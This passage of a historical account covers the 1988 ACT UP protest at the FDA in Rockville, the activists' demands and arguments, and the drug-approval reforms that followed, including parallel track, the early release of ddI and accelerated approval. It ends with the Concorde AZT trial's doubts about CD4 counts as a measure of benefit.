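Organizers scheduled the protest for October 11, just after the AIDS memorial quilt was displayed in Washington, when many sympathizers would already be in the city. A national coalition called ACT NOW coordinated the chapters. According to the ACT UP Oral History Project's *Seize Control of the FDA*, activists spent the previous afternoon outside the federal health department, staging a mock trial of people they accused of obstructing the fight against AIDS.

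The group's media committee sent out a press kit and arranged interviews in advance. Douglas Crimp, who took part, recalled that the committee "sold" the protest to reporters almost like a Hollywood movie. Protesters lined up with placards naming their home states so journalists could find someone local to interview. Crimp thought the coverage was unusually accurate and sympathetic because reporters knew what the story was before they arrived.

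### The demands

The committee condensed the handbook into a few demands that reporters could repeat:

- The FDA should shorten the approval process and give patients immediate access to any drug that had passed Phase 1 safety tests and ought to work in theory.
- Researchers should stop running double-blind trials with placebos. They could compare new drugs with existing ones or with each other.
- The FDA should refuse to tolerate trials that barred participants from taking medicine to prevent infections.
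- Trials should admit people from every affected group, including women, people of color and people who injected drugs.
- Private insurers and Medicaid, the public insurance program for people on low incomes, should pay for experimental drugs.

The FDA had no power to grant the last of these. It had more influence over who entered trials, because it reviewed the trial plans. Researchers often excluded women because a drug might harm a fetus. They also excluded people who had ever injected drugs, and even those people's sexual partners, because they considered them unreliable. *AIDS Movement Seizes Control*, a report written for The Nation weeks after the protest, says an ACT UP member who worked for New York City replied that drug users in Brooklyn trials had cooperated well. Nobody had tested AZT on people who injected drugs, and they were now tolerating it very poorly.

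ACT UP's committee for people of color and other neglected groups came to the protest in T-shirts that read "WE DIE -- THEY DO NOTHING". The Gotham Center's *The majority of people dying of AIDS were people of color* reproduces the fine print, which defined "they" to include both candidates in that autumn's presidential election.

The first demand was the most radical, though activists made it sound modest. They said they were "not asking the FDA to release drugs without safety or efficacy", only to act faster. But a drug that has passed Phase 1 may not work at all. Suramin didn't work, though in theory it should have. Some of the same activists later founded the Treatment Action Group, and Treatment Action Group (1995) cited two relevant figures. The drug industry's trade association counted one approval for every five drugs that entered human testing, and an FDA official estimated that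 about 70 percent of drugs got through Phase 1. As a rough estimate from these figures, fewer than three in ten of the drugs ACT UP wanted released would ever have won approval.

Early release can save lives on average even when most drugs fail, as long as researchers still finish the trials, so odds like these do not refute the case for it.

### The day itself

Protesters were blocking the doors, the walkways and a road at the FDA's offices in Rockville, Maryland, when employees arrived for work. Police in helmets and surgical gloves began making arrests shortly after 8:30 a.m., according to the Los Angeles Times' *Police Arrest AIDS Protesters Blocking Access to FDA Offices*. Protesters then held up the police buses for 20 minutes. Someone set off a small smoke bomb, and others raised an effigy of President Reagan on a flagpole. Six people briefly got inside the building.

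Peter Staley, the former bond trader who had learned of his illness in 1985, climbed the front of the building and taped up a banner with ACT UP's slogan, "SILENCE = DEATH". Others sold dextran sulfate outside, a drug the FDA had not approved.

Organizers put the crowd at between 1,100 and 1,500, and participants' records usually give the higher figure. The Nation, which sympathized with the protest, counted 1,000. Arrest counts also vary. The same-day newspaper report gave at least 120 while police were still making arrests, and the Los Angeles Times' *FDA Cuts Time Required to Approve Drugs* gave about 150 the following week. WETA reports nearly 175, the Wojnarowicz Foundation 176, and Epstein 200, which may be rounded.

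Accounts also differ on whether the protesters closed the agency. The Nation reported that they shut it down for the day. Police did send some workers home, but WETA describes others taking photographs from the windows while the crowd below chanted "Get to work!" Stopping the FDA's work would have been an odd aim for people who wanted it to review drugs faster. The protesters wanted coverage and got it, including an appearance by Staley on CNN the same day, where the conservative commentator Pat Buchanan agreed that a person with AIDS should be able to take any drug that gave him hope.

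### Turning statistics into victims

Critics of the drug lag had never been able to name the victims of delay, and the protesters presented themselves as those victims. One chant began "Fifty-two will die today". That figure was, if anything, too low, since about 58 Americans a day died of AIDS in 1988. Protesters lay on the ground with cardboard tombstones behind their heads that read, for example, "Killed by FDA" and "I got the placebo". Television viewers saw people who had AIDS, or whose friends had died of it, act out deaths that an economist had previously only estimated.

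The argument on the tombstones also left out a step. The FDA killed a patient only if it kept from him a drug that would have saved him; otherwise, he died of the disease. The protest made the deaths vivid but did not show that such a drug existed.

Larry Kramer had argued in a book of essays that inaction can cause a holocaust, whether or not anyone intends it, and he compared Reagan and federal health officials to the Nazis because of "similar results". This argument let activists accuse officials of mass killing without having to prove malice. But if failing to act counts as killing, then the FDA was no guiltier than Congress or the drug companies. This is why the handbook's claim that the agency was actively blocking drugs mattered so much.

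A second argument was about who should weigh the risks. The FDA had refused to release one promising drug because it caused blindness in some tests, and some patients said they would gladly risk their sight to stay alive. Vito Russo, a writer and ACT UP member, told a newspaper that he would rather take his chances with an experimental drug. Takach quotes him as saying, "The side effect of AIDS is death." Martin Delaney of Project Inform compared the agency to Big Brother and wanted it to work for the nation's health as well as guard against bad drugs.

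It is hard to tell a dying adult that a drug is too dangerous to try, but that patient's choice can affect what doctors learn for others. Ellen Cooper, who ran the FDA's antiviral drug division, argued that early, widespread access to unproven drugs could slow or even halt the trials that find better treatments. She sympathized with the individual patient but gave priority to the larger number who would benefit from the research.

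Delaney replied that it was "morally offensive" to use access to treatment to force people into trials. He also told a meeting of infectious disease specialists that the policy was ruining their research. Desperate patients were bribing their way into trials, secretly taking other drugs, sharing pills and dropping out when they learned they were on placebo. He argued that if such patients could get the drug elsewhere, those who still volunteered would follow the rules. Cooper and Delaney disagreed partly about how many patients would volunteer for a trial when they did not have to, and neither had much evidence in 1988.

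### How laypeople won a hearing from scientists

The crowd in Rockville chanted, "We're the experts, let us in!" In 1988 their claim to expertise was still mostly a hope. Epstein (1995), in *The Construction of Lay Expertise*, identifies four ways activists got researchers to take them seriously.

Activists set out to learn the technical language. Harrington stayed up one night listing the words he needed to understand, and the list grew into a 50-page glossary for other members. Iris Long, who had spent 20 years as a pharmaceutical chemist, taught newcomers. Douglas Richman, the AZT investigator who had defended the placebo group, recalled that Harrington's first talk to researchers was so inaccurate that he would have punished a medical student for it. Richman later considered him a "very sophisticated" contributor. His praise carries some weight because he had opposed the activists on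 an important question.

Activists also presented themselves as the voice of the patients. Researchers needed people to join trials and follow the rules, and ACT UP could plausibly help or hinder both. Its claim to speak for patients was weaker, since most of its New York members did not have HIV. A prominent gay researcher asked why activists should represent the gay community when he belonged to it too. Michelle Roland, a San Francisco activist who later went to medical school, came to agree with part of this criticism, saying that she had represented activists and "never represented people with AIDS."

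Activists also combined moral arguments with scientific ones. Admitting women and drug users to trials was fairer, and it showed doctors how a drug worked in the people who would take it. Researchers who wanted to exclude these groups had to answer both arguments.

The activists' last method was to take sides in existing scientific disputes. In 1983 Alvan Feinstein, a Yale authority on clinical trials, had distinguished "fastidious" from "pragmatic" trials. Fastidious researchers choose very similar patients and forbid other medicines, so that nothing obscures the drug's effect. Pragmatic researchers admit the mixture of patients that doctors see in practice, and accept messier data to get an answer doctors can use. John James explained the distinction in *AIDS Treatment News*, and activists took the pragmatic side.

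The activists' case was strongest where the fastidious rules hurt people. Terry Sutton, an activist who was losing his sight to a viral infection of the retina, could not join a trial of a drug that might have saved it, because he had already taken another drug for the condition. His roommate was putting off treatment to stay eligible for a better trial later. "You only get to be a pure subject once," Sutton said shortly before his death in 1989. But pragmatic trials usually need more patients to detect the same effect, because their patients differ more from one another.

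### Protest outside, negotiation inside

About two weeks after the protest, a small group of activists met FDA officials. David Barr, the lawyer from the New York chapter, told Epstein that the demonstration "was theater and we knew it was theater". At the meeting, the group raised about five issues rather than reading out forty demands. They chose issues that the officials in the room could act on, and decided beforehand which mattered most.

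Activists called this the inside-outside strategy. In Michigan Public's *How To Demand A Medical Breakthrough*, the historian David France explains that the protests got activists into meetings with officials, who would not have listened without workable proposals. The negotiators also had leverage because officials knew that a thousand people might come back.

The approach required activists to work with people they had publicly vilified, including Cooper, whom some had nicknamed the "Ice Queen". Harrington compared it to Margaret Thatcher's remark about Mikhail Gorbachev, that "we can do business", and said the group wanted to make moral points without always having to be right.

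Louis Lasagna, an early critic of the 1962 drug law, saw AIDS activists use both theater and research in early 1989, when he chaired a government committee on procedures for cancer and AIDS drugs. A well-dressed woman dying of breast cancer testified in moderate tones, while about fifty AIDS activists came "dressed in any old way" and dangled watches to show that time was running out. Lasagna said the activists had also apparently read everything he had ever written, and they quoted whatever helped their case.

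The strategy divided the movement. Some members opposed any meetings with officials. According to United in Anger, others objected that the people who gained access were mostly white, well-educated men. Harrington recalled some regret after testifying to Lasagna's committee, because activists who helped make decisions would share responsibility for the results.

Protests could also backfire. In December 1989 ACT UP disrupted a mass at St. Patrick's Cathedral in New York to protest the archbishop's opposition to condoms. One activist crumbled a communion wafer, and newspapers reported that instead of the archbishop's policies. Barr had opposed the protest and thought it ended any chance of an alliance with Latino groups. Michael Petrelis, who had shouted at the archbishop from a pew, regretted nothing and called it a catharsis. Unlike the Rockville protest, the cathedral protest was not meant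 to support a negotiation with officials who could change the rules.

### Did the FDA's delay kill people?

The protesters gave several causes of death on their tombstones. "I got the placebo" is a complaint about trial design. "As a person of color I was exempt from drug trials" is about whom researchers enrolled, and "AZT wasn't enough" is about the lack of a better drug. The FDA was much more responsible for some of these problems than for others.

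The FDA's review of completed applications was probably the smallest part of the delay, as the quick approval of AZT suggests. Estimates of the usual time to approval ranged from three to ten years, and testing took up most of it. The Nation estimated that dropping Phase 3, which the FDA had the power to do, would save three to five years. The Reagan administration had cut the agency's staff from 8,000 to 7,200, as Henry Waxman pointed out, and this may have slowed reviews.

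The activists' best case against the FDA was ganciclovir, a treatment for Sutton's eye infection. The agency had let doctors use the drug since 1984 but was slow to approve it, a delay that threatened patients' sight more than their lives. Anthony Fauci, who ran the government's AIDS trials, took the activists' side and pressed the FDA to act.

The FDA and researchers shared the blame for trial design. The agency's regulations listed four alternatives to a placebo, but it would not recommend ACT UP's proposal to compare experimental drugs with each other. It replied that placebo trials were the fastest way to learn whether a drug worked against a disease with no known cure. Eigo answered that three major trials had recently collapsed because patients would not join. Both could be right, since a placebo trial needs fewer patients than most alternatives but can't show whether a drug works if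 too few enroll.

Other delays arose at Fauci's institute. It had promised to enroll 1,000 patients in its trials by the start of 1987 but had only 350 by April. Infectious disease researchers had little experience running large trials across many hospitals. Daniel Hoth, whom Fauci hired from the National Cancer Institute to fix the problems, compared the job to building a space shuttle in Bangladesh. The approval of AZT also caused a delay, because researchers could no longer ethically give a placebo to patients with advanced AIDS and had to redesign their trials to compare new drugs with AZT.

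Drug companies also caused delays. Burroughs Wellcome took six months to let researchers combine AZT with a competitor's drug. Many companies were reluctant to offer drugs under the treatment IND, because patients who got them that way might not join a trial and might sue if the drugs harmed them. One AIDS-related drug had reached only ninety people through the program.

Above all, there were few good drugs to release. In a 1987 newspaper article, Kramer asked why the FDA was withholding eight drugs, among them ribavirin, Ampligen and AL 721. Only one of the eight, ddC, later became an approved AIDS drug. In 1988 scientists had high hopes for soluble CD4, a molecule meant to draw the virus away from immune cells, but it had no effect on HIV in patients. Even if the FDA had released all these drugs the day after the protest, it would have prevented few deaths from the virus.

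The FDA said at the time that there were no promising treatments to approve, and its spokesman complained that activists attacked it both for releasing drugs slowly and for having lax standards on AZT. The agency also noted that it had released seven experimental therapies under the treatment IND since June 1987, for AIDS, cancer, Parkinson's disease and other conditions.

The activists saw no contradiction in their complaints. Harrington wanted the FDA to be tougher on drug companies and faster for patients, and ACT UP argued that existing law let the agency meet many of the group's demands. Eigo thought the underlying problem was that the FDA "refuses to see experimental medicine as health care". Their position was consistent, but it did not produce an effective drug.

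The claim that delay killed people with AIDS is better supported for drugs against the infections that followed HIV than for drugs against the virus itself. The delay over pentamidine very likely caused deaths, but it arose at Fauci's institute, before the FDA had any results to review. Fauci later told the *Washington Post* that much of the activists' criticism had been "absolutely valid".

The activists reached a similar view. Epstein explains that they saw little use in fighting for faster approvals if there were few drugs to approve. Eight days after the protest the FDA announced faster procedures, but ACT UP was already turning its attention to the government's research. In June 1989 the New York chapter took ACT UP's *A National AIDS Treatment Research Agenda* (1989) to an international conference in Montreal. The agenda set out twelve principles for testing drugs and listed ACT UP's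 own research priorities. In 1990 more than 1,000 people demonstrated at the National Institutes of Health, the parent body of Fauci's institute.

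## The rules that changed, 1988 to 1992

The FDA loosened its control over experimental drugs in several steps between July 1988 and December 1992. Most let patients have a drug on less evidence than before. Another step came in October 1992, when Congress funded faster reviews without changing the standard of evidence.

### Importing drugs for personal use

The policy that Frank Young announced in Boston in July 1988 let patients bring unapproved drugs into the country or order them by mail. They could import up to a three-month supply, for their own use only. Each patient had to state what the drug was for and name an American doctor who would supervise the treatment. The policy covered every disease and required no evidence that the drug worked.

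Edgar and Rothman considered this the FDA's greatest concession to patients. In the 1970s the agency had fought to keep out laetrile, an unproven cancer remedy that Americans were buying in Mexico, and in 1979 the Supreme Court upheld its power to do so. Now it was letting people buy treatments from anywhere in the world. In practice it had little choice, because a government that could not keep out heroin was unlikely to stop AIDS patients from carrying pills across the border.

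The concession looks smaller in the documents Grossman cites. Since 1977, the FDA's procedures manual had allowed people to import small amounts of drugs for themselves, in their baggage or by mail. The 1988 guidance even added a requirement for a written statement that the drug was for personal use. An FDA paper explaining the guidance presented it as existing policy. The guidance's main effect was probably to inform patients publicly of what the agency would tolerate.

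The FDA still acted against sellers. When a Canadian company planned to cut its price for dextran sulfate and make mail orders easier for Americans, the agency immediately moved to block the plan because it considered this commercial promotion.

### Approval after Phase 2

Eight days after the Rockville protest, the FDA announced faster procedures for drugs that treat life-threatening or severely debilitating illnesses. The procedures, known as Subpart E after their place in the federal regulations, took effect on October 21, 1988.

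Under Subpart E, a company could meet FDA officials before it tested a drug on people, to agree on what studies the agency would need. They met again at the end of Phase 1 to plan Phase 2 trials rigorous enough to support approval without Phase 3. If those trials succeeded, the company could apply to sell the drug, and the FDA could ask for further studies once it was on sale. AZT had reached the market in much the same way. The agency expected to cut human testing time by a third to a half, according to Pink Sheet's *FDA accelerated approval reg requires replication of Phase II findings* (1988). Nichols (1991), in *Expanding Access to Investigational Therapies for HIV Infection and AIDS*, put the possible saving at two to three years.

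Companies still had to run controlled trials, and the shortcut was meant for drugs that improved survival or prevented irreversible harm. Under the rule, FDA reviewers would also start judging a drug's benefits in light of the disease's severity, because the agency reasoned that patients and doctors accept greater risks when treating a deadly disease than when treating a mild one.

Levi (1991) reports in *Unproven AIDS Therapies* that about 29 percent of drugs went no further than Phase 1, another 39 percent failed in Phase 2, and only 3 to 5 percent failed in Phase 3. If these are all shares of the drugs that entered human testing, Phase 2 stopped more than half of the drugs that reached it, and Phase 3 stopped about one in eight. Skipping Phase 3 would therefore let through fairly few useless drugs. The greater loss would be knowledge of uncommon side effects, which may not appear until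 thousands of people have taken a drug.

Edgar and Rothman also saw a risk that officials who had helped a company plan a trial would find it hard to say later that it was designed to answer the wrong question. The early meetings also took up time at an agency already short of staff.

Congress went further soon afterwards, when it passed AIDS amendments in 1988. It ordered the government to set up a public database of AIDS trials and to test the underground drugs that patients were already taking. It also created a committee of doctors who treated many AIDS patients to recommend promising drugs for study.

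### Parallel track

Subpart E could not help people who were likely to die before Phase 2 ended. In April 1988, six months before the Rockville protest, Jim Eigo of ACT UP presented a proposal for these patients to officials and researchers from Anthony Fauci's institute. When a drug entered Phase 2, its maker would also supply it to people with HIV who could not join the trial and had no other reasonable treatment. The trial would continue on one track while these patients received the drug on another. This would allow expanded access earlier than the treatment IND, which the FDA mostly granted when trials were nearly over.

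Fauci at first took the usual scientific view that only controlled trials could show whether a drug worked, and that early access must not compete with them. Members of ACT UP and Martin Delaney of Project Inform spent many months trying to change his mind. He came around because parallel track would not draw participants away from trials if it took only people who could not enter one, and because trials might run better, as Delaney had argued, if desperate patients could get the drug elsewhere.

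In June 1989 Delaney took Fauci to the San Francisco apartment of a partially blind man with AIDS. The man could not take ganciclovir, which might save his sight, without giving up AZT, which was keeping him alive. Fauci endorsed parallel track the next day at a Project Inform meeting, according to Peter Staley's speech *"Annus Horribilis" and The War on Science*.

Fauci had not warned the FDA, the researchers who ran his institute's trials, or his superior, James Mason, the assistant secretary for health. Levi, who interviewed many of the people involved, writes that Mason was reportedly angry. Only the FDA could legally release a drug, so Fauci became a hero to the activists while Young came under pressure to act. Young, whom one activist described as "tired of being out-Fauci-ed", told the *New York Times* that he had been pushing the idea just as much. At a congressional hearing on July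 19, Mason presented an administration position very close to the activists'.

A wide range of AIDS organizations then agreed on terms. A drug would qualify once researchers had found a reasonably safe range of doses and some preliminary evidence that it worked. Patients would qualify if the standard treatment had failed them or made them too ill to keep taking it, or if none existed. People could also qualify if they were too sick for a trial, lived too far from one, or needed other medicines that the trial prohibited.

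Some activists wanted to go further and let anyone take the drug, including people who could have joined a trial. Neil Schram, who led the AIDS task force of a gay and lesbian doctors' association, objected that patients would not have enough information to choose sensibly among untested drugs. William Schultz, a lawyer with the consumer group Public Citizen, supported parallel track but proposed judging any version of it by whether it would have released laetrile. Laetrile could presumably have passed a Phase 1 safety study, though nobody had evidence that it worked. Schultz also predicted that patients with other diseases would demand whatever the FDA gave to people with AIDS.

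Pink Sheet's *FDA PARALLEL TRACK PROCESS* reports that the AIDS groups insisted on a policy statement because they feared a formal regulation would take too long. The government published a draft in May 1990, but according to Pink Sheet it then spent more than a year at the White House budget office. The final policy did not appear until April 15, 1992. President Reagan had given that office its power over new rules so that it would reduce regulation, but in this case it delayed a policy that loosened regulation.

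Some commenters on the draft wanted to stop companies from supplying a drug through parallel track until its Phase 2 trials were full. The FDA refused, pointing out that anyone who could join the trials was already ineligible for parallel track.

By March 1998 only one drug, d4T, had gone through the formal policy, according to FDA's *Expanded Access and Expedited Approval of New Therapies Related to HIV/AIDS*. It reached about 12,000 people. David Kessler, who had succeeded Young as commissioner, said 85 percent of them were white. He explained in the *Charles C. Leighton Memorial Lecture* (1994) that tens of thousands of people with HIV had no private doctor or other regular care through which to get such a drug.

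### The early release of ddI

The most important use of parallel track was for the drug ddI, before the policy existed. ddI blocks the same viral enzyme as AZT, and it was the first drug of its kind since AZT to get through Phase 1. Results presented at the Montreal conference in June 1989 suggested that it would spare patients some of AZT's worst side effects, and people began to call it AZT "without tears". But Pink Sheet reported that in one early study of ddI, eight patients developed nerve damage and six developed pancreatitis, an inflammation of the pancreas.

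Bristol-Myers, which made ddI, had no legal duty to release it early. At first the company and the FDA favored a narrow program, while the activists wanted the drug for anyone willing to take an informed risk. In late July 1989 officials, company staff, activists and doctors who treated AIDS patients met in New York to discuss the program, though normally only the FDA and the company would have taken part. The group agreed to supply people who had "no other options", and spent the next two months deciding who qualified.

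The government announced the result on September 28, 1989. It had three parts:

- Fauci's institute would run three Phase 2 trials with 2,600 patients. Two compared ddI with AZT, and the third compared different doses of ddI.
- People who could not tolerate AZT could get ddI through a treatment IND.
- People whom AZT was failing to help could get it through an open safety study, which had no control group.

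The second and third parts were only for people who did not qualify for a trial or lived too far from one. Bristol-Myers supplied the drug free. Levi points out that this also helped the company, by introducing ddI to most of the country's AIDS doctors before it could legally advertise the drug. The early release probably improved ddI's chances of approval too, since the FDA would have found it awkward to reject a drug whose release it had encouraged, unless the results were very bad.

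Patients joined the free program much faster than they joined the trials. By late November some researchers were complaining that early access was taking away their volunteers. Bristol-Myers replied that its records showed the recipients could not have joined a trial. Nobody had set up an independent evaluation, so neither side could prove its case.

In March 1990 newspapers reported that people in the free program were dying at a much higher rate than people in the trials. One Harvard faculty member called the death rates "an absolute disgrace". The FDA, AIDS advocates and the company answered that most or all of the difference was due to these patients having been sicker from the start. That was very likely, since the program had admitted people who were too sick for a trial or whom AZT had failed. But the program had no control group, so nobody could tell whether ddI had also killed some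 of them.

Estimates of how many people took ddI before its approval vary. Harrington (1996) gives 16,000, the FDA more than 21,000 and Kessler 26,000. Staley said in his speech that 35,000 had taken it by the end of 1989, which is hard to reconcile with the FDA's lower total for the whole two years. Even the lowest figure is six times the number of patients planned for the trials.

### Approval on a blood count

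In December 1990 Project Inform led a campaign to speed up the licensing of ddI and a related drug, ddC. Delaney attacked Ellen Cooper, the head of the FDA's antiviral division, for her handling of it, and Cooper asked to leave the post that week. Many activists defended her, including some who had fought with her, according to the Los Angeles Times (1990).

Bristol-Myers applied for approval of ddI in April 1991. According to Kessler (1991), in *NIH Grand Rounds*, the application contained only Phase 1 trials and relied mostly on historical controls, the records of earlier patients. Five years earlier, Mathilde Krim had wanted researchers to test AZT against historical controls. The company also had safety reports on almost 8,000 people who had taken ddI outside the trials.

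Kessler knew that the controlled trials would provide much better evidence within a year, but thousands of patients were no longer benefiting from AZT. So the researchers on one trial let the FDA see their patients' CD4 counts while the trial was still running. They had assigned some patients who had already taken AZT to stay on it and others to switch to ddI. After eight weeks, counts were still falling in the patients on AZT but had risen in those on ddI by about 15 cells per cubic millimeter of blood, a small gain given that healthy people usually have more than 500.

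The FDA approved ddI in October 1991, six months after the application. It told Bristol-Myers that the company had not yet shown that ddI had any effect on patients' health, that it must submit the full trial results, and that it would have to take ddI off the market if those results were disappointing.

The results arrived within seven months. Patients who switched to ddI did better than those who stayed on AZT, though Harrington calls the benefit modest. Pancreatitis killed a few of the patients who took ddI. In April 1992 the FDA's advisers voted 7 to 2 to recommend the drug on this evidence, BioWorld reported. The agency then allowed more patients to use it and lowered the dose. Thousands of people had therefore been taking more than they needed, which is the kind of mistake that fuller trials before approval are meant to prevent.

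### Accelerated approval

The FDA turned the ddI decision into a general rule, called accelerated approval or Subpart H. It proposed the rule on April 15, 1992, the same day it published the final parallel track policy, and issued it on December 11.

Accelerated approval covers drugs for serious or life-threatening diseases that offer a meaningful advantage over existing treatments. The company must show in trials that its drug improves a surrogate endpoint, such as the CD4 count, that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit to patients. After approval, the company must complete further studies to confirm the benefit. If the studies do not confirm the benefit, or the company does not carry them out, the FDA can withdraw the drug through a shorter procedure than usual.

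Subpart E had reduced the number of trials, but it was designed around ones that measured survival or serious illness. Accelerated approval let a company rely on a laboratory measure that might change within weeks. This could save more time, but patients took the risk that a drug would improve the measure without helping them.

Kessler argued that these drugs still met the same standard as any other, because companies eventually had to prove the benefit. That was true only if companies finished their studies and the FDA was willing to remove drugs that failed. By October 1994 the FDA had not removed any, and Kessler expected it would one day have to.

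### User fees

In October 1992 Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act. Drug companies began paying the FDA a fee for each application and yearly fees for their factories and the drugs they already sold. The agency used the money to hire more reviewers, and Congress could not simply cut the FDA's budget by the same amount. In return, the FDA agreed that by 1997 it would decide on 90 percent of priority applications within six months and 90 percent of standard ones within twelve.

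The law did not change what a company had to prove. It mattered less for AIDS drugs than for others because the FDA had already given AIDS drugs priority in 1987 and aimed to decide on them within 180 days. The average review took close to three years around 1990, according to Nichols, and user fees then narrowed the gap.

### How much the activists caused

Each of these changes had a history, and several groups wanted each one.

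| Change | Took effect | Earlier practice or proposal | Main supporters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal imports | July 1988 | FDA manual, 1977 | People with AIDS, Young |
| Subpart E | October 1988 | Approval of AZT without Phase 3, 1987 | Vice President Bush's task force, Young, AIDS groups |
| Parallel track | September 1989 for ddI; April 1992 as policy | Open safety studies, 1970s | ACT UP, Project Inform, Fauci |
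| Accelerated approval | October 1991 for ddI; December 1992 as a rule | Approval of the first statin, 1987 | Project Inform, Kessler, the White House |
| User fees | October 1992 | Fee proposals of the 1980s | Congress, the FDA, drug companies |

The people involved still disagree about who deserves the credit. In 2018 Kessler and several ACT UP veterans spoke at an event for the thirtieth anniversary of the Rockville protest. A writer for POZ thought Kessler's remarks implied that the FDA would have approved the new drugs in due time without any activism. Staley told the magazine that Kessler had left the activists out of the story and had not mentioned parallel track, and that many of the reforms came before Kessler became commissioner. By Staley's account, the FDA "caved immediately" once Fauci had endorsed parallel track.

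The FDA moved quickly on ddI, but ACT UP had asked for much more. A year after the protest, people without other options could get this one antiviral drug after Phase 1, whereas ACT UP had demanded that everyone be able to get every antiviral drug at that stage. The ddI trials had no placebo groups, as the activists wanted. Fauci's institute, not the FDA, made progress on another demand in October 1989, when it set up 18 community research programs, partly to reach women, people of color and people who injected drugs. In 1994 Kessler was still hearing from women who could not get into trials, and Medicaid and many other insurers generally still refused to pay for unapproved drugs.

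Kessler gave patients more credit in the 1990s than POZ was told in 2018. In *Remarks by David A. Kessler, M.D. to the FDA Anti-Viral Drug Products*, Kessler (1991) thanked the agency's own staff, the government's researchers and Bristol-Myers before saying that the FDA had "learned much from the AIDS community". His 1994 lecture described parallel track without saying who had designed it. It recalled activists scaling the walls in Rockville, and patients telling the FDA that they had no time to wait. Kessler then said that the agency had responded with new policies. In that account, officials devised the policies under pressure from patients.

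The dates rule out some of the larger claims about the Rockville protest's influence. The protest could not have caused the import policy, which came before it. Subpart E was published eight days after the protest, but Pink Sheet compared the published rule with earlier drafts, so the FDA must have been working on it already. The Task Force on Regulatory Relief, chaired by Vice President George Bush, had urged the agency to act, and Bush was running for president in an election less than three weeks after the rule came out. The protest may have affected the rule's timing or publicity.

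However, Project Inform and ACT UP had been pressing the FDA since at least 1987, well before the protest, and the agency wrote in the introduction to Subpart E that it had met informally with AIDS groups. The early drafts show that one demonstration did not produce the rule, but the FDA might not have written it without pressure from patients.

A more serious objection is that little had changed in practice. Siegel and Roberts, in *Reforming FDA Policy*, conclude that most of the reforms put into writing what the FDA had long done in exceptional cases. Doctors had arranged compassionate use by telephone since the 1960s, and in the 1970s thousands of people got experimental drugs through open safety studies. Cooper believed early release had always been possible, and that writing it down only raised false hopes when there were no drugs ready to release.

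This is largely right about the FDA's legal powers, but it understates the change in who could use them. The telephone system worked only for patients whose doctors knew which drugs were being tested and were willing to call. Written rules let patients see what they were entitled to ask for and complain when they did not get it. Levi also found no precedent for activists' role in the ddI talks. Edgar and Rothman doubted that parallel track would work, but they thought the activists had succeeded where earlier critics of the FDA had failed, by moving decisions about risk from officials to patients and their doctors.

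The activists also helped the deregulators, because liberal Democrats found it hard to refuse dying patients. Levi notes that many of the activists and congressional leaders who attacked the treatment IND rule in 1987 later supported the early release of ddI.

Parallel track is the change for which the activists can most strongly claim credit. Eigo presented the idea to Fauci's institute 14 months before the San Francisco speech, although Edgar and Rothman wrote that Fauci first suggested it, and Pink Sheet reported in 1989 that he was credited with the proposal. Fauci's support was still essential, because it led him and Young to compete for the activists' approval. Without that competition, the FDA might have studied the idea for years, as the budget office later did.

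The activists also needed a willing company. Bristol-Myers had been looking for ways to speed up the review of its AIDS drugs before the publicity began. Hoffmann-La Roche, which made ddC, refused to put its drug on parallel track until shortly before its FDA hearing in 1992. Harrington recalls that activists had campaigned against the company since 1990, while thousands of patients bought ddC underground. By the FDA's count, 6,705 people received ddC through expanded access, less than a third of the number who received ddI. The activists and the agency were the same in both cases, so most of the difference probably came from the companies.

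Credit for accelerated approval is harder to divide. Project Inform campaigned for early licensing, and Kessler took the risk of approving ddI on a small rise in CD4 counts. In 1991 the White House's Council on Competitiveness, chaired by Vice President Dan Quayle, published its own plans to change how the FDA approved drugs. Harrington suspects that President Bush's interest in deregulation helped to produce the final rule. The activists had the least to do with user fees, which Congress, the FDA and the industry negotiated. Subpart E and user fees would probably have come without ACT UP, perhaps some years later. It is much harder to believe that the FDA and Bristol-Myers, without pressure from activists, would have given ddI to more than 16,000 people before any controlled trial had shown that it worked.

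## Second thoughts about speed, 1993 to 1996

By early 1993 the FDA had approved three HIV drugs, AZT, ddI and ddC, the last two mainly on the basis of small rises in CD4 counts. All three blocked the same viral enzyme, and none worked for very long on its own, according to Treatment Action Group's *TAG at 20*. Mark Harrington, Peter Staley and other veterans of ACT UP's New York chapter had founded the Treatment Action Group (TAG) in 1992 to focus on research. In POZ's *TAG, ACT UP in Hot Fax War*, TAG member Gregg Gonsalves listed questions that nobody could answer: when patients should start AZT, when they should switch to ddI, and when they should stop treatment.

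### The Concorde trial

The first of these questions had seemed settled. In 1989 researchers in the United States stopped a trial of AZT in people who had HIV but no symptoms, because after about a year the drug was delaying illness. Doctors began prescribing AZT to healthier patients. British, Irish and French researchers had already started a similar trial, Concorde, and kept it going.

The Concorde researchers enrolled 1,749 people who had HIV but no symptoms and randomly assigned half to take AZT immediately. The others took a placebo and switched to AZT when they fell ill or, under a rule added in October 1989, when their CD4 counts stayed low and their doctors advised it. The researchers followed participants for a median of 3.3 years. They announced the first results in April 1993 and published the full report, *Concorde* (1994), a year later.

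| Result | AZT immediately | AZT later |
|---|---|---|
| Alive after three years | 92% | 94% |
| AIDS or death within three years | 18% | 18% |
| AIDS-related complex, AIDS or death within three years | 29% | 32% |
| Median change in CD4 count at three months | +20 | −9 |

Chance could easily explain the differences in the first three rows. More people died in the group that took AZT immediately (96, against 76), but 22 of the deaths across both groups probably had nothing to do with HIV or the drug, and 15 of those were in the immediate group. Several were drug overdoses or cancers. The trial showed that taking AZT early brought side effects and no lasting benefit, but not that it killed people.

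Judged by CD4 counts, however, early AZT was a success. The gap of about 30 cells between the groups appeared within three months, was far too large to be due to chance, and lasted for three years. *Concorde* said that if the researchers had relied on such measures, they might have stopped the trial early with "a false-positive result".

Concorde's results were consistent with those of the American trial. In both, fewer people in the early group became ill at first. The Americans stopped their trial while this advantage was still visible, but Concorde ran longer, and the advantage disappeared after its first year.

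A large benefit from early treatment would have shown up, even though 418 of the 872 people in the second group eventually took AZT. Before they became ill, people in that group spent only 16 percent of the time on the drug, compared with 81 percent in the other group. The researchers also pointed out that a drug that raised CD4 counts further, or for longer, might still help patients.

The gap in CD4 counts in Concorde was twice as large as the rise that had led the FDA to approve ddI, yet it made no lasting difference to patients' health. In July 1994 Gonsalves showed FDA officials the statistician Tom Fleming's analysis of 16 randomized trials of AZT and similar drugs. Rises in CD4 counts had gone with longer survival in only two of the trials, and overall the counts predicted the outcome about as well as a coin toss.

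### Access versus answers

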